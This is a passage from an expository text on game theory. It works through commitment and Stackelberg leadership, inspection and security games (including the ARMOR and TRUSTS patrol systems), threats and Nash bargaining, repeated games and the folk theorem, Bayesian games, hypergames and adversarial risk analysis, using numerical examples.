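Row always gets 1 more from a than from b. In simultaneous play Row therefore plays a, Column responds with c, and each gets 1. But if Row commits to playing a and b equally often, Column is willing to play d, and Row expects 2.5. Row gives up 1 whenever it plays b, but Column's switch to d adds 2 to Row's payoff. Column's expected payoff falls from 1 to 1/2, so the follower loses from the commitment, unlike in Harsanyi's game.

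With three or more players, von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions no longer hold.

### One linear program for each reply

In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method for finding the best commitment. For each of the follower's actions, we look for the leader's best mixed strategy among those that make this action a best response. We then compare the results and choose the best. In the last example, let α be the probability that Row plays a:

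- For Column to play c, α must be at least 1/2. Row then expects α, which is at most 1.
- For Column to play d, α must be at most 1/2. Row then expects 3α + 2(1 − α) = 2 + α, which is at most 2.5.

Row should therefore choose α = 1/2 and get Column to play d. In a larger game, each of these searches is a linear program, because both players' expected payoffs from a given follower action are linear in the leader's probabilities. There is one program for each of the follower's actions, so a computer can find the best commitment quickly even in a large table, where finding an equilibrium might take far too long.

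In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, Conitzer and Korzhyk merged the separate programs into one that finds the best correlated strategy for a leader to commit to. This gave them an easy proof that leading is at least as good as any correlated equilibrium.

### An inspector who commits

Commitment matters a great deal in the inspection game. As before, the citizen gains 5 from an offence and loses 25 if caught, while the inspector pays 5 for an inspection and earns 10 for catching an offender. Suppose an undetected offence now also costs the inspector 50:

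| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Citizen offends** | −20, 5 | 5, −50 |
| **Citizen complies** | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |

If they choose simultaneously, each must make the other indifferent:

1. The citizen is indifferent when the inspection rate is 5/25 = 1/5.
2. If the offence rate is u, the inspector expects 10u − 5 from inspecting and −50u from not inspecting. These are equal at u = 1/12.
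3. The inspector therefore expects −50/12, or about −4.17.

Now suppose the inspector commits to inspecting slightly more than one time in five. Complying then gives citizens a higher expected payoff than offending, so they comply. The inspector's only loss is the cost of inspections, about 1 on average. The inspection rate is almost the same as in equilibrium, but the inspector's expected loss is three-quarters lower.

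Committing to inspect every time would also stop all offences, but the inspector would lose 5, which is more than in equilibrium. The inspector loses less than in equilibrium by committing to inspect with a set probability instead.

The same pattern appears when an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over several periods. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, found that an inspector who commits uses the same randomised schedule as in simultaneous play. The other player randomises in simultaneous play, but when the inspector commits, that player obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain.

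The inspector relies heavily on citizens responding as the table predicts. If they all offended anyway, inspecting one time in five would give the inspector 5 × 1/5 − 50 × 4/5 = −39. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, limit this kind of risk by requiring, in each of the linear programs, that the leader's strategy guarantee at least the security level minus a chosen margin. The inspector's security level is about −4.17, from inspecting five times in six. If the inspector is prepared to risk an expected payoff as low as −10, the inspection rate must be at least 8/11, which lowers the inspector's payoff when citizens comply from −1 to about −3.64. This removes most of the gain from committing, though the inspector still does better than in equilibrium if citizens comply.

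### When the inspector prefers crime

If undetected offences cost the inspector nothing, as in the basic inspection game, the best commitment changes. At an inspection rate just over 1/5, everybody complies and the inspector loses about 1. At a rate just under 1/5, everybody offends and the inspector gains 5 from each inspection, or about 1 on average. The inspector therefore prefers to let every offence happen.

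Rewarding inspectors for catching offenders can increase crime. Let L be the inspector's loss from an undetected offence. At an inspection rate of 1/5, an inspector who lets everybody offend gains 10 × 1/5 = 2 in rewards and loses 4/5 × L from undetected offences. The inspector therefore prefers deterrence only if L is above 2.5.

Suppose L is 5, so the inspector deters offences. If the reward for each catch rises from 10 to 25, offences bring the inspector 5 in rewards and only 4 in losses, so the inspector lets them happen. The offence rate jumps from 0 to 1. In simultaneous play, the same increase in the reward would have cut the offence rate from 1/3 to 1/6.

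Tsebelis's result that penalties don't affect the offence rate doesn't hold when the inspector can commit. With the reward at 25, raising the penalty from 25 to 35 lowers to 1/7 the inspection rate at which citizens are indifferent between offending and complying. At this lower rate, the inspector would catch fewer offenders and miss more, so it's better to deter them. The higher penalty also means that deterrence takes fewer inspections.

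### Guarding several targets

An attacker who studies a guard's routine before striking acts as a follower. Korzhyk and colleagues analysed security games, in which a defender has too few guards to cover every target and an attacker chooses one target. An attack on a guarded target is always better for the defender and worse for the attacker than an attack on the same target unguarded, but the players may disagree about which targets matter most.

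In one example, there are three targets and one guard. The attacker gets 1 from an unguarded target and 0 from a guarded one. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching the attacker at the first, second or third target, and 0 if the attack succeeds.

| Defender's approach | Probability of guarding each target | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 | 6/11 |
| Equilibrium | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 6/11 |
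| Commitment | almost 1/3 each | almost 1 |

Maximin evens out the defender's payoffs, so it puts the guard mostly at the first target, where a capture is worth least. In equilibrium, the defender guards all three targets equally because the attacker must be indifferent between them. A defender who commits guards the third target very slightly less than the others, so the attacker goes there, where a capture is worth 3.

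This near-agreement between commitment and equilibrium is useful because a defender often can't tell whether attackers are watching. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender's optimal commitment is always an equilibrium strategy too, if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of it. They assumed that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. Equilibrium strategies in these games are also interchangeable, so the defender can't pick the wrong equilibrium.

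The proof relies on the fact that more cover at the attacked target always helps the defender. Suppose a commitment leaves the attacker with a higher payoff than the minimum the defender could force. The defender could then add some cover at all of the attacker's favourite targets while keeping them the favourites. The attacker would still attack one of them, and the defender would do better. So the best commitment must hold the attacker's payoff to that minimum, and in security games every strategy that does so is an equilibrium strategy.

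It can fail if guards have to cover targets in fixed groups. In this example, a single patrol can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4:

| Target | Attacker's payoff if covered / uncovered | Defender's payoff if covered / uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 5 | 10 / 9 |
| 2 | 3 / 4 | −2 / −3 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |

The attacker never wants to attack target 3 or 4, so in simultaneous play the patrol always covers targets 1 and 2. The attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2. If the defender commits to covering targets 1 and 2 only half the time, the attacker expects 3.5 from attacking either one and is willing to attack target 1, which gives the defender 9.5. In simultaneous play, a defender who expected an attack on target 1 would cover it every time, and the attacker would switch back to target 2.

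Such cases seem uncommon. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many combinations of guards and patrol routes. When the attacker could strike only once, the best commitment was not an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6% of the games, and this share fell to zero as the number of routes grew.

The optimal commitment and the equilibrium strategy differed much more often when the attacker could strike two or three targets at once. An attack on one target may be very harmful to the defender even if a guard there would do little to reduce the harm. Guarding that target can divert an attacker who observes the defender's strategy, but if the attacker can't observe it, the guard is more useful elsewhere. In one game with two attacks, the optimal commitment guards such a target two-thirds of the time and the attacker avoids it, whereas in the only equilibrium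 the target is never guarded and always attacked.

Los Angeles International Airport began using a system built on these ideas in 2007. ARMOR, short for Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes, randomises both the police checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and the patrols with bomb-sniffing dogs. Each patrol or checkpoint protects a single terminal, so the commitment strategy is also an equilibrium strategy. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), internal evaluations led the police to keep using the system for the next ten years. But attacks on airports are so rare that we can learn little from their absence about whether ARMOR prevented any.

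The evidence on fare evasion is better. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes TRUSTS, a system for scheduling patrols on the Los Angeles Metro, as the only one of these systems that researchers had truly evaluated in the field. They compared its schedules with random schedules that officers could adjust based on what they knew about that day's conditions. Over 21 days, the game-theoretic schedules did better by a statistically significant margin. The comparison supports the schedules as a whole but doesn't show how much of the improvement came from commitment.

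### Threats and promises

A leader who commits to one strategy has to carry it out whatever the follower does. A threat is cheaper, because the player has to act only if the opponent disobeys. Take the earlier market-entry game, in which Row may enter a market and Column may respond with a price war:

| | Column keeps the peace | Column starts a price war |
|---|---|---|
| **Row enters** | 5, 3 | 0, 1 |
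| **Row stays out** | 2, 6 | 2, 4 |

In equilibrium, Row enters and Column gets 3. Column could try to prevent this in several ways:

- If Column commits to a price war whatever happens, Row stays out and Column gets 4.
- If Column commits to a price war just over three times in five, Row still stays out and Column gets almost 4.8.
- If Column can wait for Row's move and credibly threaten a price war only in response to entry, Row stays out and Column gets 6.

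Once Row has entered, Column gets 1 from a price war and 3 from peace, so Column would rather not carry out its threat. The threat is therefore not credible, and Row will ignore it if Row understands this.

Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* is largely about how people make such threats believable. One of its main conclusions is that a player can gain by giving up options or lowering its own payoff from some of them. Suppose Column signs a contract that obliges it to pay a third party 3 if it tolerates entry. Column would then get 0 from tolerating entry and 1 from a price war, so Row believes the threat and stays out, and Column never has to pay. A player can get a similar effect by staking its reputation on the threat or by handing the decision to an agent who has orders to fight.

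Threats can also be larger than necessary. Row stays out if the chance of a price war is above 3/5, so Column doesn't need to threaten a guaranteed war. If Row enters anyway, perhaps because it misunderstood, Column's expected payoff is 1.8 with a 3/5 chance of war, compared with 1 if war is guaranteed. Schelling wrote about threats that leave something to chance, such as sending troops into a crisis that neither government fully controls. A country that would never deliberately start a nuclear war may still be able to threaten a risk of one.

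For a commitment to work, the opponent must also learn of it in time. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can expect a payoff of 4, since the other driver's best response is to swerve. But if both drivers throw away their steering wheels at the same moment, or if one isn't looking, they crash. The opportunity to commit can make a conflict more dangerous, because each side has a reason to commit first.

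A promise works by rewarding the opponent, so the player who makes it gives something up when it succeeds, rather than when it fails, as with a threat. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* considers leaders who commit both to a strategy and to payments that depend on what the follower does. To get the follower to choose a particular action, the leader has to pay only the difference between what the follower would get from that action and what it would get from its best alternative.

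In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each suspect gets 3 if both stay silent and 1 if both confess, and a suspect who confesses alone gets 4 while the other gets 0. If the suspects can transfer payoffs one for one, Row can commit to confess and to pay Column 1 for staying silent. Column gets 1 either way and so is willing to accept, and Row gets 4 − 1 = 3. Row would get only 2 by committing to stay silent and paying Column 1 to do the same. In the original equilibrium both suspects confess and get 1, so the promise to pay for silence while confessing triples Row's payoff and leaves Column no better off.

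### Bargaining with threats

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), John Nash proposed a way to value threats when both players can make binding threats and then negotiate. Each player first commits to a threat, the strategy they will use if negotiations fail. The players then bargain, and Nash argued that they will choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get if both threats were carried out.

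The result is easiest to see when players can transfer payoffs one for one. Let T be the largest total they can get by cooperating, and let d₁ and d₂ be their payoffs if they carry out their threats. The product is largest when they share the gain equally:

- Row gets d₁ + (T − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (T + d₁ − d₂)/2.
- Column gets (T − d₁ + d₂)/2.

Row therefore chooses the threat that makes d₁ − d₂ as large as possible, and Column chooses the one that makes it as small as possible. Although the players bargain over a shared gain, they choose their threats in a zero-sum game. In the market-entry game, Row's payoff minus Column's is:

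| | Column threatens peace | Column threatens a price war |
|---|---|---|
| **Row threatens to enter** | 2 | −1 |
| **Row threatens to stay out** | −4 | −2 |

Row's best threat is to enter, whatever Column threatens, so Column threatens a price war. If both carried out their threats, Row would get 0 and Column 1. The largest total in the original table is 8, which is 7 more than they would get together from the threats. Splitting that gain equally leaves Row with 3.5 and Column with 4.5. For example, Row could enter and pay Column 1.5 to avoid the price war.

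A price war is a useful threat for Column because it would lower Column's payoff by 2 but Row's by 5. If Column could not threaten one, the players would get 5 and 3 and would have nothing to negotiate.

Comparing differences in payoffs was a poor guide in the simultaneous game because it gave the players new aims and depended on arbitrary units. Neither objection applies here, because the players want a favorable difference only to raise their own final payoffs, and the rate at which they can transfer payoffs provides a common unit. If they can't make transfers, the common unit comes from the rate at which one player's payoff can rise as the other's falls near the final agreement. Nash proved that both players always have optimal threats and that these lead to a single pair of final payoffs.

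Nash's theory gives a definite solution because it assumes that players must carry out their threats if they don't agree. If Column can't bind itself, it faces Schelling's problem again, because it would prefer to abandon its threat.

### Meeting again

Players who can't bind themselves to an agreement may still keep it if they expect to meet again. Suppose two firms play the Prisoner's Dilemma every month. Each gets 3 if both keep prices high and 1 if both undercut. A firm that undercuts alone gets 4, and the other gets 0.

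The discount factor δ is how much a payoff next month is worth compared with the same payoff now. It may be below 1 because the firms are impatient or because this month may be their last. Each firm keeps its price high until one of them undercuts, and then both undercut forever.

A firm that undercuts gets 4 instead of 3 this month, a gain of 1. It then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later month, a loss of 2 each time. Those later losses are worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ). The firm has no reason to undercut if this total is at least 1, so the agreement holds when δ is at least 1/3.

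A shorter punishment deters cheating only if the firms are more patient. If both firms undercut for one month and then return to high prices, a firm that breaks the agreement loses 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. With two months of punishment, δ must be at least about 0.37. Short punishments do less damage when a firm cuts its price by mistake, or when its rival wrongly thinks it did.

The agreement also depends on the firms not knowing when the game will end. If both know in advance which month is the last, both undercut in that month because neither can be punished later. Nothing they do in the month before can change this, so they undercut in the month before too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, so they undercut from the first month on.

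### The folk theorem

High prices are only one of many arrangements that repeated play can support. By the folk theorem, the repeated game has an equilibrium with any pair of average payoffs that the players could produce by playing the cells of the table in some proportion, as long as each player gets more than their security level and both are patient enough.

Von Neumann's theorem shows that an opponent can push a player down to their security level, but no lower. A player who breaks an agreement can therefore expect the opponent to switch to a minimax strategy as punishment. If the agreement was worth more to the player than the security level, the threat of a long enough punishment keeps a patient player from breaking it.

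Punishing can hurt the punisher, so this threat also has to be credible. In Harsanyi's game, Row's minimax strategy can leave Row with an expected payoff of only 0.4. In Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin's 1986 solution for two players, both use their minimax strategies for a limited time and then return to the agreement. If either refuses to take part, the punishment starts again.

The floor in Harsanyi's game is 3/2 for Row and 8/5 for Column. The players could average 2 and 2.5 by agreeing to alternate between (3, 1) and (1, 4), with Column always playing x and Row alternating between x and y. When Row is supposed to play y, playing x would bring 3 instead of 1, so Row would have no reason to keep the agreement in a single round. But if the players respond to any breach by playing the one-shot equilibrium forever, the agreement holds when the discount factor δ is at least about 0.76. Column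 is tempted in the rounds when Row plays x, because y would bring 2 instead of 1, but a lower δ is enough to keep Column to the agreement.

In a constant-sum game, repetition doesn't help in this way. The players' security levels already add up to the total payoff, so no agreement can give both players more.

### Too many equilibria

The folk theorem shows that opponents can cooperate without a contract, but it doesn't predict that they will. Undercutting each other every month is still an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, however patient the firms are.

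It doesn't determine how the players share the gains either. In Harsanyi's game, even among agreements that no other agreement improves on for both players, Row's average payoff can be anywhere from 1.5, when Column averages 3.25, to 2.6, when Column averages 1.6. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one firm could insist on undercutting every second month while the other always keeps its price high, so that the first averages 3.5 and the second 1.5. The exploited firm still gets more than the 1 it could expect if the agreement broke down, so it has a reason to accept if it is patient enough.

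More patience makes this problem worse because it allows more agreements. The payoffs alone don't determine which one the players will choose, so they have to settle on one by negotiating, following custom or making the first demand. The threat of punishment may also fail to deter a breach if the firms expect to renegotiate, because both would do better to forgive the breach and return to high prices than to punish each other forever.

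Repeated play can have a more definite result when only one side looks ahead. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2010) modelled an inspector who plans for the long run and a population of would-be offenders who care only about the present and don't calculate perfectly. This inspector gets the same payoff as one who can commit to an inspection rate. Skipping an inspection saves money today, but it encourages offences that the inspector must deal with later.

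## What if the players do not know each other's payoffs?

Commitments, threats, punishments and ordinary equilibrium strategies work only if a player knows the opponent's payoffs, which the opponent has good reasons to hide. A maximin player needs to know only their own payoffs, but a player who wants to do better than maximin has to estimate the opponent's.

### What a mistake costs

In Harsanyi's game, Column gets 4 in the bottom-left cell. If Row believes that this payoff is m, Row will calculate that Column is indifferent when Row plays x with probability m/(m + 1). The correct estimate gives 4/5. Suppose that Row gets the estimate wrong, and that Column predicts Row's mix and plays the best response to it:

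| Row's estimate of the 4 | Row plays x with probability | Column's best response | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | x | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | x | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| 3.9 | 0.796 | x | 2.59 | 1.61 |
| 4.1 | 0.804 | y | 0.39 | 1.61 |
| 9 | 0.90 | y | 0.20 | 1.80 |

If Row mistakes the 4 for a 9, Row gets 0.2, when maximin would have guaranteed 1.5. If Row mistakes it for a 2, the error happens to help, and Row gets 7/3.

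The size of the error matters much less than its direction. An overestimate of 0.1 lowers Row's payoff nearly as much as an overestimate of 5. In zero-sum games, small errors do little damage. Ganzfried (2021) proves in *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* that if every payoff in a player's table is within ε of the truth, the equilibrium strategy from that table guarantees at most 2ε less than the correct one. In Harsanyi's game, small errors can do large damage, because even Row's correct equilibrium strategy yields only 0.4 if Column plays y. At exactly 4/5, Column has no reason to prefer y, but even the slightest overestimate gives Column one.

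If Column doesn't predict Row's mix and plays x half the time, Row gets 1.5 whatever Row believes. So a mistaken belief is dangerous only against an opponent who knows about it.

Every error in the table gives Column more than the equilibrium payoff of 1.6, because Row's equilibrium strategy is also Row's minimax strategy. Column therefore has a reason to mislead Row, ideally into thinking that the 4 is small. Row also benefits from underestimating the 4, up to a point, but gets less than 1.5 if the estimate falls below 1/3.

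*Generation of Strategies for Environmental Deception in Two-Player Normal-Form Games* (Poston, 2015) studies this kind of deception in constant-sum games. One player can alter the payoffs that the other perceives, within a limited budget, as a pilot does by releasing flares to draw off a heat-seeking missile. Poston found thresholds at which a small change in the perceived payoffs greatly changes the equilibrium.

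A player who commits to a strategy can protect against errors about the other player's payoffs by giving up a fairly small amount of their own. In the inspection game where an offence brings 5 and the penalty is 25, inspecting just over 20% of the time deters everybody and lowers the inspector's payoff by about 1. But if the gain is really 6, that rate deters nobody. Inspecting 30% of the time lowers the inspector's payoff by 1.5 and deters citizens as long as their gain is below 7.5.

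### Types and beliefs

If Row knows that the estimate may be wrong, Row's choice depends on what Row thinks Column's payoffs are, what Row thinks Column believes about Row's payoffs, what Row thinks Column believes about Row's beliefs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the lack of progress on such games and showed how to avoid it.

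In Harsanyi's model, each player has a type, which describes what the player knows and the opponent may not: the player's own payoffs and beliefs about the opponent. The game starts with a random draw of both types from a joint probability distribution that both players know. Each player then learns their own type and uses the distribution to work out how likely each of the opponent's types is. This turns uncertainty about payoffs into uncertainty about the result of a random draw, which ordinary game theory can handle.

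In one of Harsanyi's examples, two firms are in a price war and neither knows the other's costs. For each firm, one chance event sets its costs and finances, and another determines how much it finds out about its rival. Each firm knows the results of its own two events but not the results of its rival's.

The model also covers players who don't know what the opponent is able to do. For example, an army may not know whether the enemy has enough guns for an attack. Harsanyi treats an impossible action as an available one with a very low payoff, so the army's uncertainty about the enemy's guns becomes uncertainty about the enemy's payoffs.

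In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type of every player plays a strategy that maximises its expected payoff, given its beliefs about the opponent's type and the strategy each of those types plays. For example, let Column's payoff in the bottom-left cell be 4 with probability 3/4 (the ordinary type) and 9 with probability 1/4 (the eager type). Column knows its own type, but Row knows only the probabilities.

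1. The ordinary type prefers x if Row plays x less than 80% of the time. The eager type prefers x if Row plays x less than 90% of the time.
2. Row is indifferent if the overall chance that Column plays x is 1/2.
3. If Row plays x less than 80% of the time, both types play x, and Row should always play x. Between 80% and 90%, only the eager type plays x, so the overall chance is 1/4 and Row should always play y. Above 90%, neither type plays x, and again Row should always play y.
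4. Exactly 80% works. The eager type always plays x, and the ordinary type plays x a third of the time, which gives an overall chance of 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2.

Row's expected payoff is 1.5, the ordinary type's is 1.6 and the eager type's is 2.6. If Row had known that Column was eager, Row would have played x 90% of the time and Column's expected payoff would have been only 1.8, so the eager type gains 0.8 because Row does not know its type.

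Row's best strategy depends on which type is indifferent between its choices. Row plays x 80% of the time if the probability of the eager type is below 1/2, and 90% of the time if it is above 1/2. Averaging the two possible payoffs would be a mistake. The average is 5.25, which would lead Row to play x 84% of the time. The ordinary type would then switch to y, and Row's expected payoff would fall to 0.91.

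The model no longer requires Row to know Column's payoffs, but it does require both players to know the probabilities of the types, and to know that the other knows them. Harsanyi called beliefs consistent if they can all come from one probability distribution over the types, and showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* that this distribution is then essentially unique. He thought players' beliefs normally differ because they have received different information, not because they started with different opinions. That seems reasonable for two firms in the same industry, but less so for a government and a terrorist group that work hard to deceive each other.

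### Mixing as private information

We can use types to build a numerical example of purification, Harsanyi's 1973 explanation of mixed strategies, in which a player's mix reflects the opponent's uncertainty about small private differences in payoffs. Suppose that in Harsanyi's game, Row and Column each get their own extra amount from playing x, equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. Each player sees only their own amount.

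In equilibrium, Row plays x whenever Row's extra amount is above about −0.06, and Column plays x whenever Column's extra amount is above about −0.003. Row therefore plays x 79.9% of the time and Column 51.5%. If the extra amounts are ten times smaller, the frequencies are almost exactly the 80% and 50% of the original mixed equilibrium. Harsanyi proved that in almost every game, each mixed equilibrium is the limit of equilibria like these as the private extra amounts shrink.

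Purification gives Row a reason for each choice, but equilibrium play is just as fragile as before because Row must still predict Column almost perfectly. Row's preference for one action over the other is never worth more than about 0.16 here. If Row expected Column to play x 55% of the time instead of 51.5%, Row would play x whatever the extra amount was.

### When each side sees a different game

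Players in a Bayesian game know what they are uncertain about, but in many real conflicts a side is confidently wrong about the game. P. G. Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977 to describe such cases. In the simplest kind, each player has their own view of the game and believes the opponent shares it, and only the analyst sees both views.

*Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2012) gives an example in which one player thinks the game is the Prisoner's Dilemma and the other thinks it is Chicken. We can apply it to the two countries that may mobilise over a disputed territory. Row would rather fight than give way, Column would rather give way than fight, and each assumes that the other has the same preference as itself.

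Row's decision is easy because mobilising is dominant in the game Row sees. Column sees a game with several equilibria, including one in which Column mobilises and Row backs down. If Column counts on that equilibrium, both countries mobilise and Column gets its worst outcome, war. Row then seems irrational to Column, although it chose the best strategy in the game it saw. If Column gives way instead, Row is surprised because it expected to fight.

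Sasaki and Kijima distinguish two notions of equilibrium for hypergames. In a hyper Nash equilibrium, each player takes an action that belongs to some equilibrium of the game as they see it, so both outcomes above qualify. In a best response equilibrium, each player's action is the best reply to what the other actually does, given their own payoffs. Only the outcome where Row mobilises and Column gives way is a best response equilibrium. Hyper Nash equilibrium fits a sudden crisis better, while best response equilibrium makes sense if Column has time to notice that Row is not backing down.

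A player may also be unaware of an action. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) gives the example of a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't know about scissors. That player should always choose paper, which beats rock and ties with paper. An opponent who knows that the player is unaware of scissors can win every round by choosing it. But an opponent who thinks both players know all three actions will choose each a third of the time and will win, lose and tie equally often, so knowing about scissors gives that opponent no advantage.

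Hypergame theorists describe this difference by levels. At the first level, nobody realises that the players see different games. At the second, at least one player does. Trencsenyi and colleagues compare the missing scissors to the fall of France in 1940, which Bennett and Dando analysed as a hypergame in 1979. German tanks came through the Ardennes, a route that French planners had largely dismissed. *Aristotle's fallacy* (Giesen and Bennett, 1979) used the same approach in a case study of misperception in oil shipping.

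Hypergames usually use rankings of outcomes instead of numerical payoffs. This suits historical cases, where nobody can say how much more one government valued a province than another did. Ille (2013), in *The Theory of Conflict Analysis*, considers the use of rankings an advantage of a related method by Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel, which also represents misperceptions as hypergames. But a player can't work out from rankings alone how often to play each strategy in a mix, so the approach is of little use in a game like Harsanyi's, where every equilibrium is mixed.

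Sasaki and Kijima prove that we can turn any hypergame into a Bayesian game. Each view of the game becomes a type, and each type is certain that the opponent shares its view. In the example, Row's type is certain that Column would rather fight, although the actual Column would not. A shared distribution could produce these beliefs if it gave even odds to both countries preferring to fight and both preferring to give way. But it would give zero probability to the actual case, in which their preferences differ, so chance could never pair these two players in Harsanyi's model, which draws the types from the shared distribution. In practice, hypergames differ from Bayesian games by letting players be certain of something false. Teneketzis and Castanon (1987), in *Informational Aspects of a Class of Subjective Games of Incomplete Information*, gave each player a different model of the game in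 a class of two-person nonzero-sum games, and found that these games did not have the same properties as their Bayesian counterparts.

### Forecasting the opponent

A player could also forecast what the opponent will do instead of looking for an equilibrium. David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks developed this idea in 2009 as adversarial risk analysis. The analysis is done for one player, who assigns probabilities to the opponent's actions and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

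The hard part is finding the probabilities. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) recommends working through the opponent's decision while treating everything unknown about it as random. Suppose Row thinks Column's payoff in the bottom-left cell is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 9, and that Column expects Row to play x 80% of the time.

1. With these expectations, Column prefers x if the payoff is above 4 and y if it is below.
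2. The payoff is above 4 with probability 5/8, so this is Row's forecast that Column will play x.
3. Row expects 3 × 5/8 = 1.875 from x and 2 − 5/8 = 1.375 from y, and so plays x.

In larger problems, a computer draws thousands of possible opponents, finds the best action for each and counts how often each action comes up.

Row has to guess what Column expects, and the answer depends heavily on that guess. If Column expects Row always to play x, Column will play y whatever its payoff, and Row should play y too. To improve the guess, Row could model how Column models Row, but this starts the regress that Harsanyi wanted to avoid. Banks and colleagues suggest continuing the regress only while Row has information to support the next step, then assuming ignorance. If Row treats every expectation that Column might have as equally likely, the forecast probability that Column plays x rises to about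 80%.

Row may also not know how Column makes decisions, which Banks and colleagues call concept uncertainty. They let Row's forecast combine several ways Column might decide. Suppose Column is equally likely to be an equilibrium player, someone who chooses at random, or someone who plays the best response to a random Row. An equilibrium analysis accounts for only the first. The first two play x half the time, and the third always plays x. The overall chance of x is therefore 2/3, so Row plays x and expects a payoff of 2.

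When n players choose simultaneously, adversarial risk analysis requires n − 1 probability distributions and Bayesian game theory requires n(n − 1), according to *Insider threat modeling* (2019). With two players, that means one distribution instead of two. Banks and colleagues show that both approaches recommend the same defence if the attacker sees the defences before choosing a target. When the two sides choose at the same time, the recommendations can differ. Analysts have applied adversarial risk analysis to piracy and to routing convoys past possible ambushes, where it would be odd to assume that the enemy shares the defender's beliefs.

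### Is a forecast enough?

Given the forecast in the example, Row's best choice is to play x every time. If Column can work this out, Column plays y and Row gets 0. Long before adversarial risk analysis existed, people disagreed about whether a rational player should worry about this.

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued that a player should treat the opponent's choice like any other unknown, assign it probabilities and maximise expected payoff. They thought the search for solution concepts, such as equilibrium, had blurred the difference between advising players and predicting what they will do. Harsanyi objected in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that this approach ignores the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be.

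The value of that information depends on the game. In the market-entry game, a Row who thinks a price war is 70% likely expects 1.5 from entering and stays out. But a price war always lowers Column's own payoff, so a Row who knows that Column is rational should enter and get 5. Harsanyi's objection is convincing there, but it is much weaker in Harsanyi's own game. Column can justify either action by some belief about Row, and each of those beliefs is consistent with Row being rational. Knowing that Column is rational therefore doesn't rule out either action, so Row has to base the forecast on something else. Forecasting that Column will play its equilibrium strategy also doesn't help Row choose, because every strategy then gives Row the same expected payoff of 1.5.

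Kadane and Larkey could also reply that a sensible forecast already includes whatever Row knows about Column's rationality. The disagreement is then about whether rational players must arrive at one particular forecast. *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann*, a comment on the exchange, described the two positions as "virtually first cousins" but recommended that managers still pay attention to the differences. One practical difference is that a forecast is only as good as the evidence behind it, and Row may have very little evidence in a first encounter with a secretive opponent.

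### An opponent who watches and imitates

The opposite problem arises when the opponent has plenty of evidence. *On the conflict between inducing confusion and attaining payoff* (Pelta and Yager, 2009) models an actor who repeatedly faces an observer. In each round, the actor chooses a response to a situation and the observer tries to guess it. Only the actor knows what each response is worth, but the observer remembers how the actor responded to the same situation before.

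The actor gets the full value of the response if the observer guesses wrong, and nothing if the observer guesses right. An actor who always picks the most valuable response soon becomes predictable and earns nothing, while one who picks at random is hard to predict but often chooses responses of low value.

The observer guesses each response as often as the actor has used it. An actor who chooses at random among the k best responses will therefore eventually be caught one time in k. Villacorta and Pelta (2011), in *Theoretical Analysis of Expected Payoff in an Adversarial Domain*, worked out what this earns if the best response is worth 1 and each of the others is worth α less than the one before it. The average value of the k best is 1 − α(k − 1)/2, so the actor's expected payoff per round is

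(k − 1)/k × (1 − α(k − 1)/2).

With α = 0.05 and k = 6, this is 5/6 × 0.875, or about 0.729. No other k gives a higher payoff. Choosing between only the two best responses earns 0.4875, and choosing among all twenty earns about 0.499. In general, the best k is close to the square root of 1 + 2/α, so the actor should choose among more responses when they are similar in value. In Villacorta and Pelta's simulations of 250 rounds, the actor earned slightly more than the formula predicts when k was small, because the observer had to guess blindly at first.

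This is not an equilibrium analysis, because the observer follows a fixed rule that the actor can exploit. Take three responses worth 1, 0.8 and 0.5, and compare this observer with one who knows the actor's mix and always makes the guess that hurts the actor most:

| Actor's probabilities | Against the imitating observer | Against the most damaging guess |
|---|---|---|
| Best against the imitator: 0.38, 0.35, 0.26 | 0.516 | 0.415 |
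| In proportion to value: 0.43, 0.35, 0.22 | 0.512 | 0.387 |
| All three equally | 0.511 | 0.433 |
| Equilibrium: 0.24, 0.29, 0.47 | 0.471 | 0.471 |

The actor does best against the imitator by using the most valuable response most often, but uses it least in the equilibrium mix because a well-informed observer would most want to block it. The actor gains about 0.045 by exploiting the imitator and loses about 0.056 if the observer turns out to be cleverer than an imitator.

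The equilibrium in the table assumes that the observer wants to minimise the actor's payoff, which makes the game zero-sum. If the observer only wants to guess correctly as often as possible, the game is no longer constant-sum, and in equilibrium the actor uses all three responses equally often. The actor's expected payoff is still 0.471, but the actor can't find the right mix without knowing what the observer wants.

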